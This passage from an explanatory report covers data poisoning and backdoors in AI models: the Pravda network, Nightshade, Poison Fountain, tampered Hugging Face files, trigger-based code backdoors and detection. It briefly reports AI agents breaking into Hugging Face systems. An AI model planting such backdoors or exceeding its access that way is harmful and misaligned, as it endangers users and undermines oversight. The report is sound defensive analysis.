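Only one of the chatbots' other 30 responses with Pravda links identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. About a third presented the sites as one side of "conflicting reports".

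### Gaps in what others have written

Five of the 13 prompts came from NewsGuard's test, five concerned very specific stories that appeared only on Pravda sites, and three concerned broad claims that well-known media had already refuted. The prompts about specific stories, some of which involved biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia, produced 20 of the 34 Pravda citations. NewsGuard's prompts produced the other 14, and the prompts about broad claims produced none in 96 answers.

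Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches the web for such a subject uses whatever it finds. They think data voids are a better explanation than successful grooming, because grooming should have produced Pravda citations on all kinds of subjects.

The pattern is good evidence that most users will rarely see this material. It is weaker evidence against manipulation, because manipulators would have the best chance of success in a data void. Someone can invent a story about a laboratory in Armenia, publish it on 90 sites, and be the only source when a chatbot looks it up. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people may create data voids deliberately, and *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by the extremism and disinformation research group ISD, describes hostile actors targeting them.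 Alyukov and colleagues' study is also small, and its 416 responses are far from independent because they came from repeating the same 13 prompts 32 times each.

### Training data or live search

The Pravda text could reach a chatbot's answer through the training data or through a web search the chatbot runs when the user asks. Only the first is data poisoning. Miller's *AI Manipulation* calls the second "RAG poisoning", after retrieval-augmented generation, which means giving a model documents to use in its answer. The attacker publishes a page that the search is likely to return and doesn't need to change the model.

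The remedy depends on whether a chatbot found a claim through live search or learned it in training. A developer can block a site today, and the chatbot will stop citing it in live search. A claim learned in training remains after the site is blocked, so the developer would have to correct it with further training or rebuild the model without the text.

Most of the published evidence suggests that chatbots found the Pravda articles through live search rather than training. One chatbot in NewsGuard's test cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, and NewsGuard published its results on 6 March. No developer could have collected the article, trained a model on it and released the model in two weeks. A chatbot that links to a source has also generally run a search. NewsGuard's report referred to both the chatbots' "retrieved data" and the saturation of training data, and news coverage often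 did not distinguish between them.

Chatbots repeated 18% of the false news claims NewsGuard tested in 2024 and 35% in August 2025, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). Mezha reports that McKenzie Sadeghi, a NewsGuard editor, linked the rise to chatbots starting to search the web instead of declining to answer.

Researchers could separate the two explanations more directly:

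- They could ask the same question with web search switched off. If the false claim disappears, it came from the search.
- They could use only claims that first appeared after the model's training data ended, which the model can't have learned in training.
- They could give a base model, one that has had no post-training, the opening of a Pravda article and see whether it continues word for word.
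- A developer could train two otherwise identical models, one without the Pravda pages, and compare their answers. This would be the strongest test, and the most expensive.

The first test can't identify Pravda as the source, because a model may have learned the same claim from RT or from a newspaper that quoted it to refute it. The Pravda network's translation errors might help identify it. The American Sunlight Project noticed that the network's translation software often writes BRICS, the group of emerging economies, as "BRIKS", after the Russian spelling. A model that repeated a story along with several such errors would be better evidence that the story came from Pravda than a model that repeated only the story.

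### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) comes closest to testing the training explanation. DFRLab searched Common Crawl for pages from the network's English-language site and found 37 up to November 2024 and about 40,000 by November 2025. The site's operators publish a full list of its pages for crawlers to follow, which makes the pages easy to collect.

These pages have entered an open dataset in large numbers, though 40,000 pages are only about 0.002% of the two billion in a single monthly crawl. Whether they reach a model depends on each developer's filtering and deduplication, which may remove many of the near-identical copies.

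The researchers then gave the opening sentences of known articles to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta. They couldn't test Pravda this way, because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and most Pravda articles are newer. They tested other propaganda instead:

| Material | In Common Crawl | Reproduced by the model |
|---|---|---|
| An RT article of January 2023 on alleged US biological laboratories in Ukraine | Captured at least 17 times in 2023 | Almost word for word |
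| Reliable Russian News, part of a Russian operation named Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| News sites of Glassbridge, a pro-China network | Page shells without article text | No |
| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release on an Iraq War documentary | Text captured | Almost word for word |

The Glassbridge articles didn't enter the archive because their pages load the text with a script, which also kept out most advertisements. The Doppelgänger result is more informative because thousands of pages reached the archive, but the model couldn't continue their text. Meta may have filtered them out, or the model may have trained on them without memorising the wording.

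DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data. The RT result shows that the model trained on the article or a copy of it. But RT published the article for human readers, and a model that can complete a text doesn't necessarily present it as true when answering a question. A historian would want a language model that can report what RT wrote. DFRLab also cites the 250-document experiment, but that threshold applies to a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish, not to false claims.

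Wikipedia is another possible route. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to the network's sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Almost four-fifths were in the Russian and Ukrainian editions. But a link gives a model only the sentence that a Wikipedia editor wrote beside it, not the linked article. Many of the links in the Ukrainian edition support accounts of Russian military losses, which the network's operators are unlikely to want publicized. Editors who needed a source for a local event may have added them.

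Fully open models would allow a better test. Anyone can search the web portion of Olmo 3's training data for Pravda addresses, which would at least show whether the pages passed one developer's filters, but none of these studies included such a search.

### Later tests

More recent tests use different claims, so their results can't be compared directly with those of NewsGuard's March 2025 test. In January 2026, NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on 10 false news claims, and the chatbots repeated them more than 28% of the time, according to its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). These were general news claims, not specifically Pravda's.

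According to Euronews (2026), the British think tank Demos took 50 claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda outlet that presents itself as a human rights group. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that of 3,000 responses from five models, about one in six supported or amplified the claims, 52% refuted them, and 31% used them without mentioning their origin.

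The US broadcaster NPR reported more encouraging results in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and NPR judged that the chatbots did surprisingly well. NDR's test is the closest to a retest of the Pravda network itself. Chatbots named the network as a source for 2 of 30 queries, or about 7%. This is close to the 8% that Alyukov and colleagues found, but 30 queries are too few to establish a trend.

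### Pictures altered in protest

Some artists want to poison training data because developers have used their pictures without permission or payment. In January 2024, researchers at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a free program that slightly alters a picture before the artist posts it.

Suppose the picture *x* shows a dog. The program takes a picture *a* of something else, such as a cat, and looks for a small change *δ* that makes

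‖*F*(*x* + *δ*) − *F*(*a*)‖

as small as possible, while keeping the change hard for a person to see. *F* is the part of an image model that turns a picture into numbers. To a person the result still looks like a dog, and its caption still says "dog", but the model receives numbers typical of a cat. After enough such examples, a request for a dog produces something like a cat. Carlini and colleagues' swapped pictures would look wrong to anyone who compared them with their captions, whereas these would not.

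*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reports that fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt one prompt in the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. A model may train on hundreds of millions of pictures, but only a small share concern any one word, and the attacker has to outweigh only those. The damage also spread to related words, so poisoning "fantasy art" affected pictures of dragons. But the researchers tested large models by training them further on a comparatively small set of pictures. A developer who trains a new model on a fresh crawl would mix the altered pictures with far more clean ones.

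Developers can also remove the alterations. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (*LightShed*, 2025) trained a program to recognise and subtract the pattern that Nightshade leaves. In their tests, the program detected altered pictures with 99.98% accuracy. Nightshade's makers could change the pattern, but artists can't update pictures that crawlers have already copied, and developers can clean those copies as new tools appear.

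Nightshade's creators say they want to raise the cost of training on unlicensed pictures until paying artists becomes the better choice. This could work without damaging any model if developers spend enough on detecting altered images. No developer is known to have said publicly that Nightshade damaged a model or changed the developer's licensing decisions.

### Corrupted text and the people it could harm

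Website owners have tried similar methods with text. Some run crawler traps like the one Zhang and colleagues rebuilt, mainly to waste crawlers' time and punish those that ignore robots.txt. The single trap page the researchers found in FineWeb is very unlikely to affect a model.

The Poison Fountain campaign, which The Register reported on in January 2026, aims to damage the models themselves. Its anonymous organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity. They ask website owners to pass crawlers corrupted text from the campaign's server, mostly computer code with subtle errors. They cite the 250-document experiment as a reason to think a small group can succeed.

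That experiment supports them less than they suppose, because thousands of unrelated programming errors share no pattern for a model to learn. These errors are closer to the general corruption that Halder and colleagues studied, which clean data dilutes. A few hundred participating websites would also supply a tiny share of a web crawl. No known public test has shown the campaign's text making a model worse.

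If the campaign did work, it would harm some people who had no say in how the model was trained. For example, a programmer might copy a faulty security check from a chatbot into a hospital's software and put patients at risk. DFRLab expects smaller developers and those who release open models to be more exposed to tampered crawls, because they rely more on public data and tend to filter it less strictly. University groups are in the same position, while the large companies that the protesters oppose can afford better filters.

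Protesters can reasonably tell a company that takes text without asking that it has no right to expect the text to be accurate, but that is not a reasonable answer to the programmer or the patients. Nightshade is easier to defend on this point because a distorted picture of a dog rarely endangers anyone, but it can also spoil a dataset that researchers use for harmless purposes.

### No confirmed case in a deployed model

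No confirmed case of poisoned open data changing a deployed model's behaviour appears in the reports on Pravda by NewsGuard, the American Sunlight Project and DFRLab, the study by Alyukov and colleagues, or the later tests by Demos, NDR and NPR. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, reprints NewsGuard's report under a title that describes the network as "allegedly" seeding AI models. When Demos published its findings, OpenAI and Mistral replied with general statements about filtering and disinformation. In InternetUA's summary of the replies, neither company mentions contaminated training data.

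The protest campaigns have produced no confirmed case either, and Carlini and colleagues reported in 2023 that their search of LAION-400M found no sign of exploitation. An undisclosed case is possible, because companies have little reason to announce that their models learned from poisoned text and outsiders can't inspect most training sets. None of the reports on Pravda or the later chatbot tests attributes a financial loss to poisoned training data.

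## Tampered datasets and models on shared repositories

Most developers download a dataset that somebody else has prepared, and often a pretrained model to fine-tune on it, from a shared repository such as Hugging Face rather than process a web crawl themselves. An attacker can therefore bypass the crawl and its filters by tampering with the finished files or uploading new ones. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, calls this reliance on public datasets and other people's models a major vulnerability, because no single organisation can fully check what it downloads.

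### What a downloader takes on trust

Anyone can open an account on Hugging Face and upload a dataset or a model. The site stores the files in a folder with a history of changes. The folder's address combines the account name with a title, such as "example-lab/medical-questions". Developers usually download the files with one line of code that contains this address.

The address shows which account published the files, but not who controls the account. An attacker could register a name one letter away from that of a well-known laboratory. If a platform also lets new users register the names of deleted accounts, any program that still requests a model under an old name will receive the new holder's files. A platform can prevent this by never reissuing a name. Expired domains create the same problem for lists of image links, except that a domain costs a few dollars and an account is free.

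A program that downloads a dataset or model normally fetches the newest version unless the developer specifies another, and the newest version may differ from the one the developer tested. Owners usually change files for good reasons, as Hugging Face did when it repaired FineWeb, but anyone who steals an owner's password can change them in the same way.

Developers also trust the files themselves. People can read a dataset, though hardly anyone reads all of it, but they can't make sense of the billions of numbers in a model's weights. Some models also come with their own program code because standard software doesn't support their design. Users typically have to approve this code before it runs, and it can then do anything they could do on that computer.

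Finally, downloaders have to trust the platform itself, because an intruder in its systems might be able to alter files under any name. AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models were involved. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, cautions that such findings cover only the systems and records that investigators examined, and that finding no altered package does not prove the intruders lacked the access to alter one.

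### Malicious code in model files

A malicious file can attack the downloader's computer without affecting how any model behaves. Many older model files use pickle, a format from the programming language Python that stores data with instructions for rebuilding it. The computer follows those instructions when it opens the file, so an attacker can add a command that steals passwords or installs other software.

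Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a count by JFrog, another security company, of 400 models with malicious code among more than a million on Hugging Face, or less than 0.04%. The blog Hive Security describes two more, found by the security company ReversingLabs. The harm depends on how many people download these models, which the counts don't measure. A single malicious model under a trusted name could reach thousands of people.

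Developers can remove most of this risk by using current software and refusing to run code from strangers. PyTorch, the most widely used library for training models, used to run the instructions in a pickle file by default. Since version 2.6, it accepts only numerical data and a short list of safe types unless the user changes the setting. Newer formats such as safetensors contain no instructions.

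### Poisoned content in harmless files

A poisoned dataset can be a plain text file that is safe to open. The harm comes later, when a developer trains a model on it and other people use that model. A backdoored model is just as safe to open, because the attacker has changed only its numerical weights. A virus scanner finds nothing in either file, and wiping the computer doesn't help.

This distinction is less clear for coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and model files can lead such an agent to run an attacker's code. The model learns to write the malicious code, which is not in the files themselves, and the agent then runs it on the user's machine.

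No comparable count of poisoned models exists. *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), an essay by Semgrep, a company that makes tools for finding flaws in code, reports no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. It also argues that nobody can reliably detect such poisoning, which makes the lack of evidence less reassuring. Carlini and colleagues could compare old and new copies of the images in LAION-400M, but a model that was poisoned from the start has no clean copy for comparison.

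### Ten poisoned examples

In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for Semgrep, showed how cheaply one person can alter an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. According to Digital Trends, which drew on a report in The Register, she first fine-tuned a model to use different JavaScript coding conventions, even when the user told it not to. After this worked easily, she found that ten poisoned examples were enough to make the model produce code with a flaw that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100.

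In a social media post, she called the result a real backdoor, according to Dir.bg's *Отравянето на отворени AI модели струва под 100 долара*. Neither article describes a trigger, so it isn't clear whether the model wrote unsafe code for everyone, which a reviewer might well notice, or only in response to a trigger. Digital Trends also doesn't name the model or give its failure rate. It reports that larger models were easier to compromise but gives no figures.

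Ten is far fewer than the 250 documents in the pretraining experiment by Souly and colleagues, but the two numbers don't conflict. Paxton-Fear started with a finished model and trained it a little further. Unlike an outsider who slips text into someone else's training data, she could also choose every setting, including the learning rate, which strongly affects how many poisoned examples an attack needs.

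Others have reported similar results with clearer triggers. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher altered five open-weight models of different designs with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that takes much less computation to train than the whole model. The altered models inserted malicious code every time they were asked to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, but behaved normally in every other task the researcher tried. *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, by slabb, reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery did something similar to a 7-billion-parameter model for under $50. A coding agent that used the model stole credentials when a request contained one particular phrase.

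AISLE's trigger would be especially hard to find because it is an ordinary kind of task rather than a strange string. A company that never works on the kernel could use the model for years without encountering the backdoor, and a kernel developer would have no reason to suspect their request had set it off.

### Getting others to use an altered model

Paxton-Fear altered only her own copy of the model, so nobody who downloaded the original from the publisher's page was at risk. Her demonstration shows that tampering with a model takes little effort, but not that anyone else would use the altered model.

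An attacker would still have to get the altered model to its victims. They could take over the original publisher's account, or upload the copy under a new name and give people a reason to prefer it. The second method is plausible because people often download modified versions of well-known models, such as copies compressed to run on a home computer, tuned for a specialist task, or "abliterated" to remove the model's tendency to refuse requests. An attacker could make one of these modifications properly, publish good test scores, and add a backdoor.

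AISLE mentions PoisonGPT, an earlier demonstration in which researchers uploaded an altered model to a public hub. But an upload alone doesn't show that anyone was harmed, and most of the million or so models on Hugging Face probably have very few users. The hardest part for an attacker is likely to be earning a reputation, which takes much longer than an hour.

Tampering with an open dataset avoids some of this difficulty, because nobody would have to choose a stranger's model over the original. Ten bad examples in a popular fine-tuning dataset would reach every developer who trained on it. The attacker would no longer control the training settings or the other data each developer mixed in, so ten examples might well be too few. But a successful attack could affect many models published by laboratories that people already trust.

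### Pinned versions and hashes

Developers can protect themselves against later changes by pinning a version, which means telling the download program to always fetch one exact version. On Hugging Face, a version's identifier is a hash calculated from the files and their history. If someone alters a file, the new version gets a new identifier, and a program pinned to the old identifier won't download it. The developer has to pin this identifier rather than a label such as "main" or "v1.0", because the owner can move a label to different files.

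flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a reply to the company's essay, relies on this point. A hostile fine-tune is a new file with a new hash, so it doesn't affect anyone who has pinned the original release. The reply adds that users of a closed model have no such protection, since the company that runs it can replace it without telling them. Both points are correct, and Paxton-Fear's altered copy would indeed have been harmless to anyone with a pinned original. But pinning doesn't help a user who deliberately chose the altered copy, or one whose original was already poisoned. In both cases it guarantees that the user gets the same bad file every time.

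Pinning also blocks repairs. A developer who pinned FineWeb before Hugging Face fixed its deduplication bug would still be training on the faulty version. Similarly, if a maintainer removes poisoned records from a dataset, developers who pinned an earlier version keep those records until they update. They therefore have to follow the maintainer's announcements and test each new version before they switch.

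A hash published on the same page as the file reveals a damaged download but gives limited protection against tampering, because an intruder who can replace the file may be able to replace the hash too. Developers get more protection from a hash they recorded earlier or obtained from somewhere the intruder doesn't control.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature ties a file to its publisher. The publisher's software computes a hash of the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the publisher's public key can then check the signature against the file. This exposes an altered copy on another site, or a file from an account with a similar name, because only the holder of the secret key can produce a matching signature. But the signature will also be valid if the publisher signs a poisoned file.

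Suppose a university laboratory collects 10,000 programming questions and answers from a public forum and doesn't notice that an attacker wrote ten of the answers. The laboratory signs the dataset and publishes it. A developer who downloads the file can use the valid signature to confirm that it is the dataset the laboratory released, but the file still contains the ten poisoned answers.

A signature can also mislead people about who published a file. On 1 June 2026, attackers released more than 90 malicious versions of 32 software packages under a Red Hat name on npm, the main repository for JavaScript code. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* explains that they had hijacked the credentials of an automated publishing system, so the packages came with SLSA signatures, which record how and where a publisher built its software. A valid signature therefore shows only that someone with access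 to the publisher's key or publishing system released the file. These packages were ordinary software, but a signed model would be open to the same attack.

### Provenance records and retraining

A provenance record for a model would list its base model, the exact versions of its datasets, and its training code. If someone later found poison in one of those datasets, these records would show which models to withdraw. But uploaders write most of these descriptions themselves, so an attacker can leave out the poisoned part.

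Semgrep illustrates the problem with a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson. Thompson described tampering with a compiler, which turns source code into a working program. The tampered compiler added a backdoor to whatever it compiled, including new versions of itself, so a programmer who read the source code would find nothing wrong. Similarly, a model fine-tuned from a poisoned one can inherit a backdoor, even if all the fine-tuning data are clean.

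flyingpenguin answers that programmers have a remedy for Thompson's attack. They can build the compiler again with an independent one and compare the results. For a model, the equivalent is to train it again from the recorded data, which outsiders can do only if the developer has published the data as well as the weights. This is a good argument for fully open models such as Olmo 3, but the comparison works less well for models than for compilers:

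- Retraining a large model can cost millions of dollars in computing.
- Two training runs rarely give exactly the same weights, because small differences in the order of calculations add up. The auditor would have to compare how the two models behave, and might never try the trigger.
- If the poison is in the recorded data, the retrained model will learn it too, and the comparison will show no difference.

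Retraining a model on the same public data could reveal that its developer secretly used other data or that an intruder later altered the weights, but it can't reveal that an outsider planted text in that public data.

### Scanning a model for backdoors

A working scan of the finished model would avoid these problems, because it would detect a backdoor however it got there. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to develop such scans, and in 2022 extended it to removing backdoors. The programme concentrated on finished models because many organisations get models from others and never see the training data. Research teams built detectors, and separate evaluators tested them on models the teams had not seen.

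Weight analysis, one of the two main methods the teams used, checks a model's learned numbers for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast, and it did best on small models when the tester had similar models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor were too faint to stand out.

Trigger inversion starts from a suspected bad output and works backward to find an input that causes it. For an image classifier *f*, a tester can take some ordinary pictures *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, choose a label *y*, and search for the alteration *t* that minimises

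*L*(*f*(*x*₁ + *t*), *y*) + … + *L*(*f*(*x*ₙ + *t*), *y*) + *λ*‖*t*‖,

where *L* measures how far the model's answer is from *y*, and the last term favours small alterations. If a tiny patch makes the model label almost every picture "speed limit", the patch is probably a trigger or something close to it. The tester repeats the search for each label. Reese and colleagues consider this arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew, but it needs much more computing than weight analysis.

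Language models are much harder to scan. A classifier has a fixed list of labels to try, but a language model could misbehave in countless ways, and the tester has to guess which one to look for. There are also too many possible triggers to try, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ strings of five tokens. Searching for a trigger by small adjustments works less well on text than on pictures, because words can't be changed gradually. The trigger may not even be a fixed string. In AISLE's experiment, it was a type of task. Reese and colleagues conclude that the traditional methods are obsolete for today's large language models, and call the situation a security crisis.

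Later work may improve the detection of backdoored models. In February, Microsoft (2026) announced research on properties that backdoored language models share, as a basis for scanning open-weight models at scale. flyingpenguin cites a test by Anthropic in which a detector separated bad behaviour from normal behaviour in backdoored models with a score above 99%. The detector used the model's internal activity during a response, so it could raise an alarm only when the trigger was present. Anthropic had also built the models and knew what to look for. Such a detector may be useful for monitoring a model in use, but a downloader can't use it to establish whether a file is clean.

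Even a good scanner would raise many false alarms on a large repository. Suppose 100 out of a million models have a backdoor, and a scanner catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It would flag 95 bad models and 9,999 clean ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged models would have a backdoor. The scanner is more useful to a bank or hospital that has narrowed its choice to three models and can investigate every alarm.

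Some alarms will also come from faults that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues found that models develop "natural trojans" when they learn a false shortcut, such as associating cows with grass because most photographs of cows include it. An attacker who discovers the shortcut can exploit it much like a backdoor, so a user still has reason to fix it. But an investigator can't treat a trigger as proof of sabotage.

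Removing a backdoor is no easier than finding one. The methods that TrojAI tested weakened backdoors but could not guarantee that none remained, and nobody yet knows how to remove a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance. It is safer to go back to a version from before the tampering, if one exists and the developer kept a record of it. Otherwise the developer has to use a different model or pay to train a new one.

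## A Chinese tax fraud and a sabotaged training run at ByteDance

None of the tampering described so far has a documented financial loss. People often cite two other cases when they estimate losses from attacks on machine learning. In Shanghai, fraudsters got past the face check of a government tax service and issued false invoices, and the usual figure is $77 million. At ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, an intern interfered with model training, and the first figure to spread was $10 million. Nobody has shown that a victim lost either amount.

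### A video in place of a live face

China's State Taxation Administration uses invoices to track payments and catch tax evasion, so anyone who wants to issue them online first has to prove their identity. The service that the fraudsters deceived verified identity with a face check on a mobile phone. Such a check compares the user's face with an identity photograph and tests for liveness, for instance by asking the user to blink or nod.

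The fraudsters bought identity details and high-definition photographs of real people on an online black market, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*. They used an app to turn the photographs into videos in which the faces nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. A modified phone then sent the video to the tax service instead of footage from its own camera. Once the service accepted these identities, a shell company could issue invoices to clients for business that never took place.

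This was an evasion attack, because the attackers gave a finished system a misleading input and did not tamper with its training. The case is in ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government. PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, a copy of the entry, lists eight steps, from collecting the photographs to sending the invoices, none of which changes any training data or the model. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, also places the attack at the deployment stage.

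AVID also classifies it as an adversarial example, which usually means an input that an attacker has adjusted until a model misclassifies it. That label fits less well, because the part of the system that compares faces was probably right: the video did show the person whose identity the fraudsters were using. The liveness test failed, and the service wrongly assumed that the video came from the phone's camera. Cleaner training data would not have prevented these failures. The service needed a way to verify the video's source.

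### From false invoices to "losses"

The figure comes from prosecutors in Shanghai's Hongkou district, who valued the false invoices at 500 million yuan, or $76.2 million. The South China Morning Post reported this, citing the Xinhua Daily Telegraph, a state newspaper. According to the same article, the group made "millions of yuan". If that means less than ten million, the group took in less than about $1.5 million, or 2% of the value of the invoices. The 500 million yuan must therefore be the total written on the invoices, not what customers paid for them.

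Weiss (2021), in *Fraudsters Use Deepfake Biometrics to Hack China's Taxation System*, kept this distinction and described fake invoices worth as much as 500 million yuan. Within the year, other accounts had dropped it, including Griffin (2021), *In a world first Chinese hackers spoofed biometric authentication systems*, whose headline says the hackers stole $76 million.

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue gave the figure much more authority. In its wording, which AVID and PromptRiskDB both reproduce, two individuals "were able to fraudulently collect $77 million". The extra $0.8 million probably reflects a different exchange rate, since 500 million yuan comes to $77 million at about 6.49 yuan to the dollar. The serious error is the change of verb, which turns the amount printed on invoices into cash that two people received. In a November fact sheet, MITRE (2023) then wrote of "losses of over $77 million"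 and offered the case as evidence of real attacks on AI systems. The case does show that such attacks happen, but the fact sheet gives no basis for calling the sum a loss.

Later writers have made the error worse. *AI Security Case Study*, which names a security team at the Chinese payments company Ant Group as the case's reporter, presents the $77 million as the cost to a government organisation. The prosecutors had given that figure only as the value of some documents.

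*Case Studies Page*, from an earlier version of MITRE's project, lists the camera attack alongside two cases with "poisoning" in their titles, one of them about Tay, a Microsoft chatbot. A reader who remembers only that MITRE lists attacks on machine learning, and that one of them cost $77 million, could easily attribute the loss to poisoning by mistake.

### The prosecutors' account in the Chinese press

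In October 2021, the Shanghai newspaper Xinmin Evening News reported on a briefing by the Hongkou prosecutors (Yuan, 2021). They described what is almost certainly the same case, since the district, the kind of video and its purpose all match. The case arose from a very large investigation into falsely issued ordinary value-added tax invoices. The people who made the videos had also helped others get past face checks in apps for government services, security, payments and everyday purchases. The authorities held them criminally liable for infringing citizens' personal information.

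Yuan's account casts more doubt on the ATLAS wording, because it separates the people who beat the face check from the people who issued the invoices. Yuan writes that the first group enabled the second to commit its crime. If that is right, the two men may have sold a service for a fee and never handled the invoice proceeds. The South China Morning Post describes a single group with its own shell company, so it remains uncertain who did what. The newspaper reports that the two men whom the Shanghai authorities prosecuted were named Wu and Zhou and had been operating since 2018.

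The charge may also explain why a figure for lost tax is so hard to find. A court deciding whether somebody misused personal information doesn't need to calculate how much tax the buyers of the invoices avoided. That calculation would belong to the case against the invoice issuers, or to the tax office's claims against their customers. None of the accounts of the fraud cites a court's finding on the amount of tax lost.

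The word "ordinary" also matters, because China has two kinds of value-added tax invoice. Special invoices let a buyer reclaim the tax shown on them, while ordinary ones mostly serve as proof of an expense. Both kinds are bought and sold. Chen (2023), in *Chinese Police Crack Country's First Case of Issuing Fake Invoices Through Hacking*, describes a gang that broke into a computer system, inflated a company's recorded stocks of refined oil, and sold false invoices to oil firms that used them to claim back tax. Police put that case at more than 100 billion yuan ($14.5 billion), presumably also the total written on the invoices. The Chinese authorities may describe the size of such frauds by adding up the invoices because those amounts are already written down, whereas the tax avoided has to be worked out for each buyer.

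### Face value, fee and lost tax

The sums in an invoice fraud can differ widely. Suppose a shell company charges a trading firm 20,000 yuan, or 2% of the invoiced amount, for an ordinary invoice for 1 million yuan of business advice that nobody gave. The firm records the 1 million yuan as an expense, which cuts its tax bill by 250,000 yuan if profits are taxed at 25%.

| What the sum measures | Amount in the example |
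|---|---|
| Face value of the invoice | 1,000,000 yuan |
| Seller's fee | 20,000 yuan |
| Tax the state loses | 250,000 yuan |

How much tax is lost depends on what the buyer does with the invoice. If the buyer is a firm that made no profit that year, the false expense may not reduce its tax. If an employee uses the invoice to claim back money he never spent, his employer bears most of the loss.

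At the same invented rates, 500 million yuan of invoices would earn the sellers 10 million yuan and cost the state 125 million, or about $19 million. The reports give neither the fees nor the buyers' tax rates, so this isn't an estimate for Shanghai, but it suggests that the true loss was well below $77 million, which makes sense only as an upper limit. Writers can accurately describe the case as a fraud involving false invoices with a face value of about $77 million.

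### A smaller loss and a test

Later fraud cases give a much smaller sum that is easier to interpret. Caixin's *The Heated Fight Against Facial Recognition Scams* (2022) describes how a Beijing resident named Li received a call in June 2021 from someone claiming to be a police officer. The caller questioned her about alleged money laundering, and she moved money to a newly opened account at the Bank of Communications to prove her innocence. Within minutes, 430,000 yuan ($60,680) was gone. The bank was supposed to verify such a transfer by facial recognition.

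That is a direct loss, with a victim, a date and a bank that would have records of the payment, but it is less than a thousandth of the ATLAS figure. The face check explains only part of the loss, because the caller had first persuaded Li to put her savings where the thieves could reach them. The story also rests on what Li told the magazine.

A conviction doesn't necessarily show how much money was lost. BTW Media's *How criminals used AI face apps to swindle users* reports prison sentences and fines in Guangzhou for people who sold personal information that buyers could turn into fake verification videos. As in Shanghai, the offence was selling personal information. To total the losses, someone would have to trace the accounts opened with the videos.

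Griffin reports that online services that defeat face checks cost 30 to 250 yuan ($4.58 to $38.15), which is low enough to make small thefts profitable. Thousands of modest losses like Li's therefore seem more likely than another case involving hundreds of millions of yuan, and they would appear in bank and police fraud records before they appeared in a catalogue of AI attacks.

In December 2025, MITRE added a similar case to ATLAS, in which a fake video replaced the camera feed in a mobile identity check of the kind banks run on new customers. The attack was a test, and Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC* attributes it to iProov's red team, an internal group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses. iProov sells face verification, so it has a commercial interest in the threat, although that doesn't make the demonstration wrong.

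MITRE labels the final step "Financial Harm", as it does in the Shanghai case, but the text under the label describes only a possible loss. According to PromptRiskDB's *Live Deepfake Image Injection to Evade Mobile KYC Verification*, the researchers "could then have caused financial harm to the victim". Anyone who counted the catalogue's cases by label would therefore record a loss that never happened.

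### The rumour about ByteDance

The ByteDance case comes closer to showing how much an attack on training can cost. In August 2024, the company dismissed Tian Keyu, a Peking University postgraduate student and an intern on its commercialisation technology team. In October, rumours spread on Chinese social media that an intern had sabotaged a training run on more than 8,000 GPUs, the chips used to train models, and had cost the company over $10 million.

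ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed the intern and acknowledged malicious interference with model training, but it rejected the figures for chips and money. Quinn, writing for the technology site DIGIT, quotes the company's statement that the intern had never worked in its AI Lab. NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore*, a syndicated Reuters story, quotes the company as calling the rumoured losses "seriously exaggerated".

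Fortune still presented the rumour as fact. The headline of *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024) states that the intern caused $10 million in damages. Translation also seems to have inflated the sum. The Chinese phrase means roughly ten million dollars or more, and Quinn's article gives it once as $10 million and once as "tens of millions".

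### What ByteDance claimed and what the court awarded

In November 2024, a court in Beijing's Haidian district accepted ByteDance's civil suit against Tian. The company asked for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. It alleged that he had tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). ByteDance said the damage was confined to one research project and did not affect its official projects or other business.

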